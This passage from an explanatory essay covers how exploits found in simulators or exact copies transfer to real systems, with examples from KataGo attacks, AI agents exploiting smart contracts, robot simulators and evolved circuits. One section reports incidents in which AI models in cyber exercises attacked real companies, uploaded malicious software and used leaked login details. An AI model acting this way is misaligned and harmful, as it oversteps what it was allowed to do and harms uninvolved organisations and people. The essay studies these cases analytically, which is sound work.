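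The main theorem applies to sets of policies in which a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, and so can change slightly in any direction. On such a set, if the model and the real system don't rank all policies identically, they must rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, unless all policies are equally good in the model or in the real system.

The proof compares the small change to a policy that raises its real value fastest with the one that raises its value in the model fastest. If these changes point in different directions, some direction raises one value and lowers the other. A step forwards and a step backwards along it give two policies that the real system and the model rank in opposite orders. Such pairs are absent from a region only if the two changes point the same way throughout it. The hard part is proving that the real system and the model then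 rank all policies the same way, including those outside the region. This holds because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and such a function cannot follow one pattern in a small region and a different one elsewhere.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

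The theorem doesn't cover a searcher choosing from a finite list of policies. The paper gives an example task with three policies where no error about transitions could reverse the ranking, because one policy earns the maximum in every state, another earns nothing in any state, and the third always earns something in between. But it gives no general condition under which the ranking for a finite list is safe from such errors.

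### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper adds a tolerance, ε. It counts a reversal only if one policy's return is more than ε higher than the other's in the real system and more than ε lower in the model. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, a tolerance of 1 ignores differences of up to the maximum reward for one step.

For both gaps to exceed ε, the model must be wrong by more than ε about at least one of the two policies. Lobel and Parr's result gives the largest possible error for any policy, so no such reversal can occur as long as that error is at most ε. Solving for the horizon gives the longest one with this guarantee:

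safe horizon = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))/2

The horizon here is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The table compares this with the limit for a strategy that earns a reward only once.

| Worst-case transition error (δ) | Safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 | Steps before the estimated chance of a single payoff can be wrong by more than 10 percentage points |
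|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 0.1% | about 33 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 1,053 |

Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate allows a strategy about a hundred times as long when there is a single payoff, but only about nine times as long when rewards come at every step.

The safe horizon is the best possible guarantee of its kind. The paper shows this with a system in which one state gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives no reward and cannot be left. In the real system, the first of two actions is safe and the second has a small chance of moving the system into the zero-reward state. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the effective horizon is 101 steps, the safe action is worth 101 in the real system and the risky one 100. With an effective horizon of 10,001 steps, they are worth 10,001 and about 5,000. The model is still wrong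 by only 1 in 10,000 at each step, but the action with the higher value in the model now loses half the possible reward.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem doesn't establish how many pairs a model reverses, or which ones. One reversed pair in a billion is enough to satisfy it, so a searcher can't conclude from it that a particular loophole is spurious, or even that spurious loopholes are common.

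The safe horizon is also a worst-case guarantee, because δ is the simulator's largest error anywhere. The shop simulator has one rule completely wrong, so its δ is 100% and its safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is only two steps. But it simulates the voucher exactly, however many steps it takes to use. In the paper's examples, which have an effective horizon of 10, the guarantee could rule out only reversals larger than 5.6 for the blurred three-state model, although that model reversed no pairs among the policies compared. For another model, it could rule out only reversals larger than 8.8, although the largest actual reversal was 0.66.

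Both theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in. In most real targets the agent can see only part of the state, a case the paper leaves for future work.

In *RENEW*, a follow-up, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) write that exploitation of imperfect models is essentially unavoidable, but that in practice it happens mostly where the model is uncertain because it has seen little data. In their maze example, a plan reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. To reduce such exploitation, they show people pairs of sequences imagined by the model, ask which looks more physically realistic, and retrain the model on the answers. Most of the questions cover the parts where the model is uncertain. In 100-cell mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct transitions from 88% to 97%.

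This should work well for walls, but it may be risky in exploit search, because correcting a simulator towards what people expect can remove real loopholes along with spurious ones. Many real loopholes look wrong too, which is partly why nobody has closed them. A judge who had never seen box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would probably have called it unrealistic, although the game's software allowed it.

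### Shorter horizons as a remedy

If errors grow with the horizon, a searcher can reduce them by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give another reason to do so. They count the policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities, with the rewards fixed. If only the immediate reward counts, there is normally just one. The number never falls as the horizon grows, and for a system with 10 states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With a long horizon, errors in the model can therefore make many more wrong policies look best. In experiments on 1,000 random systems of this size, the best horizon for planning was often shorter than the one used to judge the results, and it grew as more data was used to build the model.

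More recent learned models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon on four control tasks and found the best value was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the model's standard setting of 6. By contrast, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that received only the starting situation and then relied on its own predictions. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when planning 5 steps ahead and in 36% when planning 30 steps ahead. Five steps were too few to tell whether a plan was heading towards a distant goal, and this reduced success more than the extra prediction errors from planning further ahead did.

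The same trade-off applies to exploit search, because a short horizon rules out strategies whose benefits come late, such as locking boxes early as a hider in hide-and-seek.

Blurring a simulator can have the same effect. The three-state model mixed every transition with an equal chance of landing in any state, and the system was also equally likely to start in any of them. As a result, the model ranks all policies exactly as the real system would with an effective horizon of 2.7 steps instead of 10. Lobel and Parr similarly interpret their worst case as a simulator that discounts the future too heavily. A crude simulator of this kind may be good enough for finding quick exploits, but it will undervalue those that need long preparation.

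### Fidelity at the loophole

By the exact form of the simulation lemma, a simulator's errors can affect a strategy's result only if they occur in places the strategy reaches and change the outcome. A simulator is therefore faithful enough for a particular loophole if it contains the mechanism the loophole uses and is accurate along the steps that lead to it. This criterion is more useful than overall accuracy. For the voucher, the mechanism is the shop's failure to record that a customer has used the voucher, and the steps are what the customer must do to enter it twice.

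A loophole won't appear in a simulator that lacks the mechanism behind it, however accurate the rest of the simulator is. If the mechanism is present but the steps are somewhat inaccurate, a strategy that exploits the loophole may still work in the simulator some of the time.

By a rough calculation, a long strategy that works in the real world is much less likely to work in the simulator than a short one. Suppose the simulator has an 80% chance of containing the mechanism and a 99% chance of getting each step right, and that one wrong step makes the strategy fail there. A working strategy of five steps then passes 76% of the time, one of 100 steps 29%, and one of 300 steps 4%. In the cost model, if the rate of false passes stays the same, finding the 300-step exploit costs about 20 times as much as finding the five-step one, excluding the cost of the simulator.

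That calculation assumes a delicate strategy, which a single error ruins. A robust strategy works from many starting points and survives small disturbances. If the voucher works twice whenever a customer enters it again, the simulator can be wrong about the time, the customer's basket and the connection speed. But the simulator must also get the timing of the shop's computers right if the voucher works twice only when the second request arrives a few milliseconds after the first. In terms of the lemma, the states that a robust strategy might reach by mistake have nearly the same value as the intended ones, so confusing them matters little. A long, robust strategy can therefore need a less faithful simulator than a short, delicate one.

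The simulator also has to be accurate slightly off the best known route. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to situations near that route, which helped when they had little data. Models trained only on points very close to the route did worse, because small disturbances took the controller into situations the model hadn't been trained on.

The criterion is much easier to apply after a search than before it. Once the search has produced a strategy, the searcher can list the states the strategy passes through and compare the simulator with the real system at each one. Some of these checks may be ordinary actions that take less effort than a full attempt and attract no attention. For the double refund, the searcher would only need to find out what the real shop does with a second request. Before the search, nobody knows which path to check, so a searcher who wants to be sure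 of missing nothing needs a simulator that is accurate everywhere, which is the perfect model that Grimm and colleagues' result leads to.

Kearns and Singh offer a partial way round this. Their algorithm treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. It then plans in a partial model that contains only the known states and sends every other transition to a dead end that gives no reward. Since the dead end can't make a strategy look better than it is, any strategy that does well in the partial model will do about as well in reality. This method produces few spurious loopholes but misses every loophole that passes through an unknown state, which is a good tradeoff for someone with only one real attempt.

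They also prove that whenever the partial model contains no nearly optimal strategy, it contains one with a good chance of reaching an unknown state within the horizon. The searcher can use that strategy to collect data where the model lacks it. However, their proof requires a large number of tries for each state, and that number grows with the fourth power of the number of states. The proof also assumes that no state has a negative payoff. If straying into an unknown part of the target can set off an alarm, a strategy that looks safe in the partial model may do much worse in reality.

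## When the target can be copied exactly

A searcher can sometimes get a perfect model by running the target itself, though most systems can't be modeled perfectly. Given the same inputs and settings, a program behaves the same on the searcher's machine as on any other. The searcher can therefore make exact copies of much ordinary software, of game-playing programs, and of public blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose code and contents anyone can download.

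In an exact copy, every working strategy passes and no useless one does, so s becomes 1 and q becomes 0 in the cost model. An exploit then costs m/p for going through the candidates, plus one real trial. With the earlier round numbers, that is $1,100 instead of $100 million, and B may be little more than the price of a download. The search itself can still be expensive.

### The attack on KataGo

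KataGo is a free program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It can look ahead before each move, and Go programmers measure the amount of look-ahead in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. They assumed that the attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output, but could not look inside the network. Anyone with a copy of KataGo has at least this much access. The attacker played against a frozen copy and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the copy served as both opponent and simulator. An attacker that loses almost every game learns slowly, so training started against early, weak versions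 of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

The first attacker needed only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without look-ahead, the attacker won 99.9% of their games by getting KataGo to end them too early. A simple hand-written rule stopped this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

The researchers repeated the search against the patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, or 2,223 days on a single graphics processor. They found a different strategy, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then lose it. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Otherwise the attacker plays badly and loses to amateurs, as one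 would expect on the deflationary account.

The researchers had an exact copy of KataGo, but when the attacker predicted KataGo's replies, they mostly treated it as a player with no look-ahead. Predicting the replies perfectly would have required running KataGo's own look-ahead for each one, which multiplies the compute by the number of visits. The shortcut could make the attacker choose worse moves, but it could not produce a false success, because the attacker played its actual games against the real program.

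The automated attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its look-ahead still assumed that the opponent was KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. A Go expert on the team then learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs. The weakness was therefore much more widespread than one would infer from the attacker's low win rates, and a person could probably adapt to each opponent in ways the attacker could not.

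*GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker against language models and tested the attacks found for one model on eight others. The attacks did not always work on the other models, because the attacker had learned to study each opponent and tailor its attack. An exploit found using an exact copy of one system therefore still needs to be tested on any related system.

### What later defences achieved

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, increasing its total training compute by about half, and it won 47% of games against the defended version at 4,096 visits.

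In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others, and newly trained attackers beat all three. One of the others put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced the usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

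| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

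The attacker in the first row used 6% as much computing as its victim, and the one in the fourth row used less than 5%. Most of the attacks were variations on the ring strategy. The differences between them are slight to a human player, and a beginner can learn to avoid the trap, but training KataGo against one variation did not protect it well against the next.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defended program had 4,096 visits, and more training did not help. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But the defender has to deal with every attack somebody might find, because an attacker needs only one and can rehearse it against the finished defence.

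One of their suggestions for future work is a program that keeps updating itself while attackers try to learn its weaknesses. Such a program might never have to recognise the ring strategy in general, because an attacker's copy would soon be out of date.

### Smart contracts and the model bill

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it according to its code, without anyone approving each payment. Its code and balances are public, so a searcher can copy the chain as it stood at a given moment and try an attack on the copy. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used such copies to measure how much AI agents could steal, in a study published in December 2025 with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An agent had an hour for each contract, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent finished with more of the chain's currency than it started with. Heelan considers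 this kind of fast, automatic check necessary for exploit search to scale with spending.

The first test used 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some models' training data may have included descriptions of these attacks, so the researchers looked separately at attacks that took place after that data ended. On these, the three best models together exploited 19 of 34 contracts, for up to $4.6 million. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, later exploited every contract in its test, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

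These totals are a poor guide to profit because the researchers knew in advance that every contract had a flaw. For a more realistic estimate, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

| GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts | Amount |
|---|---|
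| Model cost per contract searched | $1.22 |
| Model cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

The $1,738 per exploit is m/p in the cost model, with contracts in place of strategies. Searching a contract cost $1.22 (m), and about one contract in 1,425 gave an exploit (p). Nearly all of the money went to contracts where the agent found nothing. The figure excludes the researchers' time.

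Two exploits are too few for a reliable estimate of profit, especially as exploits vary so much in value. Two of the 19 contracts in the earlier test accounted for 92% of the money. The return on a search therefore depends mostly on whether it finds a flaw in one of the few contracts that hold a lot of money. The cost per search is also likely to fall. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by about 70%.

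Xiao and colleagues never tried an exploit on a live blockchain, but later events suggest that both flaws were real. Four days after the agents found one of them, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the other flaw, an anonymous outsider recovered it and returned it to its owners.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

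Searchers can also copy much ordinary software exactly, although it is harder to put a dollar value on its flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that the model Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 on how large an advance the model was, it treated finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate skills.

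Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into an index on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use for securing software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

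With an exact copy, the searcher can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit and running it. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. In the cost model, a better exploit builder lowers the rate of false passes at the stage where people would otherwise have to check each report. It doesn't help with flaws that are never flagged, so the search may still miss some even though an exact copy contains all of the program's flaws.

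### Simulated exercises that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a fourth.

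In all four, Claude models were doing exercises that asked them to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs and four models:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
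- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real machines installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

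These incidents are accidental evidence of transfer, but only in a loose sense. The models worked out their attacks directly on the real systems, which they mostly described as simulated, rather than in a simulator first. The incidents do show that methods suited to a practice target can also work on real systems, at least poorly secured ones. In the first three incidents, the models got in through weak passwords, services that required no login and other basic openings, without using any complex flaws.

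The share of runs with incidents in Anthropic's reviews does not measure how often an attack that works in simulation works in reality. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with break-ins, or one in 23,501. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found seven, or one in 69 million. Most of the runs in these reviews never attacked a real system, so they were not failed attempts. The larger search also included many tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

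The count of successes has problems too. Anthropic was looking for break-ins, so it did not count real attacks that failed. Four of the seven runs attacked the same company, and the model that scanned 9,000 targets could choose a weak one. The first review also missed the fourth incident. Anthropic pointed out that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Measuring a transfer rate would require taking a set of strategies that had all worked in simulation, trying each on the real system, and recording the failures.

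A similar episode occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately gives models internet access during tests, according to its *Incident Report*. In late July 2026, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. AISI's cases alone would suggest a success rate of zero, compared with 100% for Anthropic's, which Anthropic selected for success.

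Anthropic met the same difficulty when it tried to reproduce the incidents. It could run exact copies of its own models, but it could not exactly copy the situation they had been in. In one simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what they would do on a real network.

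### Where an exact copy ends

A searcher who copies a company's software doesn't copy the settings and passwords that the company has chosen. A search of even a perfect copy of the programs involved in Anthropic's incidents would miss the weak passwords. Blockchains are unusual because a copy of the chain includes each contract's settings, which are public.

Test settings can also produce spurious loopholes. ExploitGym, a benchmark in Epoch AI's index, switches off standard security protections, so an exploit that works there may fail on a normal installation. ExploitBench, also in the index, leaves them on. In the smart-contract study, each agent started with a million units of the chain's currency, so an exploit that needs a large stake could pass the test but be useless to an attacker who can't raise the money.

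The copy's version matters too. An attacker that beat the strongest KataGo network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against an even earlier one. Wang and colleagues concluded that different versions probably have their own weaknesses. Someone searching last year's copy may find loopholes that an update has since closed, and will miss any that the update introduced.

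Hardware can change the result even when the program and its settings are identical. On a faster machine, KataGo can run more search steps, or visits, in the same time, and the attacker's win rate drops as visits increase. Some attacks also depend on physical details that a copy on different equipment won't reproduce exactly, such as how long an operation takes or how much power it draws. Bird and Layzell's radio circuit, which relied on signals from nearby computers, was an extreme case.

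Most programs also depend on connected services that the searcher can't copy. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 settled on a plan to upload malicious software to a repository, but it published nothing until about action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to get a repository account, which required an email address. Most email providers it tried were unsuitable or required a phone number, and it had no money to buy one. The repository's security systems then removed the software within about an hour. Testing on a copy of the target's software would not have revealed these obstacles.

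On a blockchain, many of the connected services are also contracts, so a copy of the chain includes them. But the copy captures only one moment, while prices and balances on the real chain keep changing. One of the two new flaws in the smart-contract study was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October 2025, but it could have been worth nearly $19,000 at the market's peak in June.

A copy of a program doesn't include the people who run and defend the system. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the most serious of AISI's cases, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and the developer refused it. Xiao and colleagues left out past thefts that relied on deceiving people or on stolen keys because their agents could not carry these out, so their results cover only attacks on the contracts' code.

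Even tests that simulate an entire network lack defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the networks had no active defenders, and a model lost no points for setting off alarms, according to passages from AISI's paper quoted in a Hacker News discussion, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

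Some real systems are not well defended, though. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

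## When the simulator is built by hand

A walking robot or a power station can't be downloaded, so to search one offline, someone has to write software that imitates it. That software contains only what its developers knew about and thought worth including. Roboticists have used such simulators for more than thirty years and routinely test the results on real machines, so robotics has the best measurements of how well hand-built simulators work. Most of this research isn't about loopholes, but it is relevant because a gait learned in simulation has to work on a real robot that the search never used, and it can fail for the same reasons as a simulated exploit.

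### From equations to a working robot

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a general procedure for moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey followed much the same steps on a small scale in an early experiment at the University of Sussex, reported in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They trained controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp.

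1. Write the physics. The simulator traced ten rays from each infrared sensor to the nearest surface and calculated what the sensor would read. It included an object's distance but left out its height, which didn't matter for these tasks.
2. Fit the parameters. The researchers measured the real robot's sensor readings and wheel speeds, and set the constants in their equations to match.
3. Search. Starting from 64 random neural networks, an evolutionary algorithm carried out 1,000 evaluations in the simulator.
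4. Test on hardware. The researchers loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and compared its behaviour with the simulation.
5. Correct. Where the two disagree, the developer adjusts the simulator and searches again.

Each evaluation consisted of two 20-second trials. On one real robot, 1,000 evaluations would have taken about 11 hours, plus the time to put the robot back at the start. Simulating them on a workstation of the time took 40 minutes. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

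The second step can go wrong even with good measurements. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot arm pushing a block across a table. If the block is hard to push, it may be heavy, or the table may be rough, and many combinations of weight and friction fit the same recording. It hardly matters which combination the developer chooses if the robot only pushes the block. But a search might try lifting it, which depends on the block's weight and not on its friction with the table. A simulator fitted to ordinary actions can therefore mispredict unusual ones.

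### Noise and the reality gap

The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs working well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave so differently. Jakobi and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to the simulator would help. They evolved controllers in simulation with no noise, with the amount measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. They did five runs for each task and noise level, then scored how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

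| Noise in the simulator | Match out of 10, avoiding obstacles | Match out of 10, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these scores by eye, with only five runs per cell, so the individual failures are more convincing. One controller from the noiseless simulator drove round the room by always turning exactly ninety degrees. It was blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as every turn was exact. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off course and hit things.

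Another controller exploited the extra noise. It steered by two light sensors, which were both barely lit when the robot faced the lamp. In the simulator with doubled noise, random fluctuations often pushed both readings up at once, and the robot drove forwards. The real sensors were too steady for this, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. Adding noise stops a search from relying on perfect repetition, but the search can also exploit the noise, because it is part of the simulator.

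The difference between how a strategy performs in a simulator and in reality is now called the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) credits a 2010 paper by Koos and others with coining the term, although it was already in the title of the Sussex paper. Muratore and colleagues also consider the Khepera experiment arguably the first successful transfer from simulation to a real robot.

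In 1997 Jakobi proposed that a simulator could be as inaccurate or incomplete as its author liked, as long as the controllers evolved to work reliably despite noise added to it. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing where to add the noise, and that it is hard to know what to vary for legged robots, for example.

### Searching for strategies that transfer

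Koos and colleagues explained the gap differently. They proposed that the best strategies in a simulator often score well because they rely on something it simulates badly. This is the optimizer's curse with a physical cause. To study it, Mouret and colleagues used a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers, and scored each gait by how far the robot travelled in 10 seconds.

In ten searches, the best gait from each covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. The real distances varied too much for a searcher to correct the simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

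Only two numbers varied, so the researchers could map almost every possible gait, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. A search that climbed the wrong peak would find a gait that did very well in the simulator but very badly on the real robot. Still, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned ones. The simulator was accurate enough in that region, so the problem was to keep the search there.

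Their solution, the transferability approach, gives the search two goals, which are to cover a long distance in the simulator and to stay where the simulator is accurate. It works as follows:

- An evolutionary algorithm keeps 40 candidate gaits and improves them over 200 generations in the simulator.
- Every 20 generations, the researchers try one candidate on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the others.
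- They measure how far the robot's real path departs from its simulated path.
- From these few measurements, a simple statistical model predicts how well the simulator will match reality for every other candidate. It uses the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading, all taken from the simulation.
- At the end, they choose the gait that goes furthest among those with a high enough predicted match.

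The statistical model's task is easier than predicting how far the robot will walk, which would amount to building a new simulator from about ten trials. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple height limit is enough to reject those gaits.

The gaits found this way covered about the same distance in reality as in simulation, and they went further on the real robot than those from any other method tested. One of the other methods searched directly on the robot with 20 trials. Another took the best simulated gait and adjusted it in ten further steps on the robot, which helped but still gave much worse gaits. Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was easy, because it involved choosing only two numbers and had many good answers.

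The best gait in each map covered about 1,500 mm, but the approach found neither. It lowers q, the rate of false passes, but does not raise s, the chance that a working strategy passes. A strategy that fails in the simulator but would succeed in reality scores badly on both goals, so the search drops it.

### Two circuits that a simulator would have missed

Two electronics experiments show how much a search can find when it runs on physical hardware instead of in a simulator. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip with rewirable logic cells so that it could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The algorithm scored each candidate by loading it onto the physical chip and measuring what it did. An engineer would normally use a clock, a counter, or a timing circuit made from resistors and capacitors,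 but the evolved circuit had none of these.

The circuit worked in a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, and its connections formed loops that ordinary design rules forbid. Some of the cells had no connection leading to the rest of the circuit, yet fixing them at a constant value affected its performance. Bird and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance (a small, unintended ability to store charge), that changed the delays inside it.

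An ordinary digital simulator treats each cell as a logic gate with an output of 0 or 1. This describes the chips well as engineers use them, because engineers design circuits so that nothing else matters. But such a simulator cannot represent stray capacitance or an influence between unconnected cells. Thompson's circuit would not have worked in the simulator, so the search would have discarded it.

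Bird and Layzell's radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own, used even more of its surroundings. The search was supposed to arrange only ten transistors, but the radio also relied on the board's tracks and on an open switch, which served as an extremely sensitive input. Early experiments rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, and no circuit oscillated. Layzell then began to reward any strong output, even noise, so a circuit could score well by amplifying a signal from the air.

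Other circuits in the same laboratory depended on equally unlikely things. One worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Adding detail to the simulator did not always make it match the physical circuits. The researchers simulated ten circuits that had oscillated in reality, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, and the simulated versions still failed to oscillate. Representing the oscilloscope as a resistance did make the simulated circuit work, but by then they already knew that the oscilloscope was involved.

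Bird and Layzell conclude that evolving a new kind of sensor in simulation is practically impossible, because the programmer has to specify in advance which parts of the environment can affect the device and how. The argument seems sound for simulators in which people list the relevant effects one at a time. A simulator that calculated every electric and magnetic field in the room would include radio waves even if nobody had thought of radios, but it would be too slow to search with.

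In this case the researchers didn't need a simulator. Setting the switches took less than a millisecond, and each circuit then needed about 7 milliseconds to settle and be measured, so 100,000 real trials would take less than 15 minutes. When the target is harmless, quick to reset and on the researchers' own bench, as it was here, searching on the real hardware takes less effort than simulating it and misses fewer exploits.

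However, an exploit found by trying things on one physical device may not work on another, so the searcher faces another reality gap between devices. When the researchers replaced the transistors in one of the oscillators with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

### Domain randomization and its price

Most robotics laboratories now deal with the gap through domain randomization, which grew out of Jakobi's use of noise. The search uses many simulators that differ in properties such as friction, weight, motor delay and lighting. Typically, each practice run uses a new random set of values, which stay fixed throughout the run. The search looks for the policy with the highest average score across all the simulators, in the hope that reality will be similar enough to one of them.

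Varying the simulator's physical settings during training discourages strategies that depend on a quirk of one setting. Muratore and colleagues compare this to preventing a student model from memorising its training data. A policy that works on slippery and rough floors, with strong and weak motors, will probably also work on a real floor with a real motor, even if nobody has measured their exact properties.

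But the search also discards real strategies that depend on one exact detail. Suppose a searcher randomizes friction across 100 simulated worlds. A sturdy strategy earns 10 points in each of them. A delicate one earns 100 points in the two worlds where the friction is just right and nothing in the other 98, for an average of 2, so the search chooses the sturdy strategy. If the real friction matches one of those two worlds, the discarded strategy would have earned ten times as much.

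This trade-off usually suits a company that wants a reliable robot. It suits exploit search less well, because many loopholes are delicate, like a voucher trick that depends on exact timing. A searcher who can tolerate some failures could instead keep any strategy that does very well in at least one plausible world, and try each of these in reality. That would keep the delicate loopholes but produce many more false passes. The searcher could also measure the target and narrow the range of worlds. Muratore and colleagues say this usually gives better final performance than a fixed range, but it requires data from the real system.

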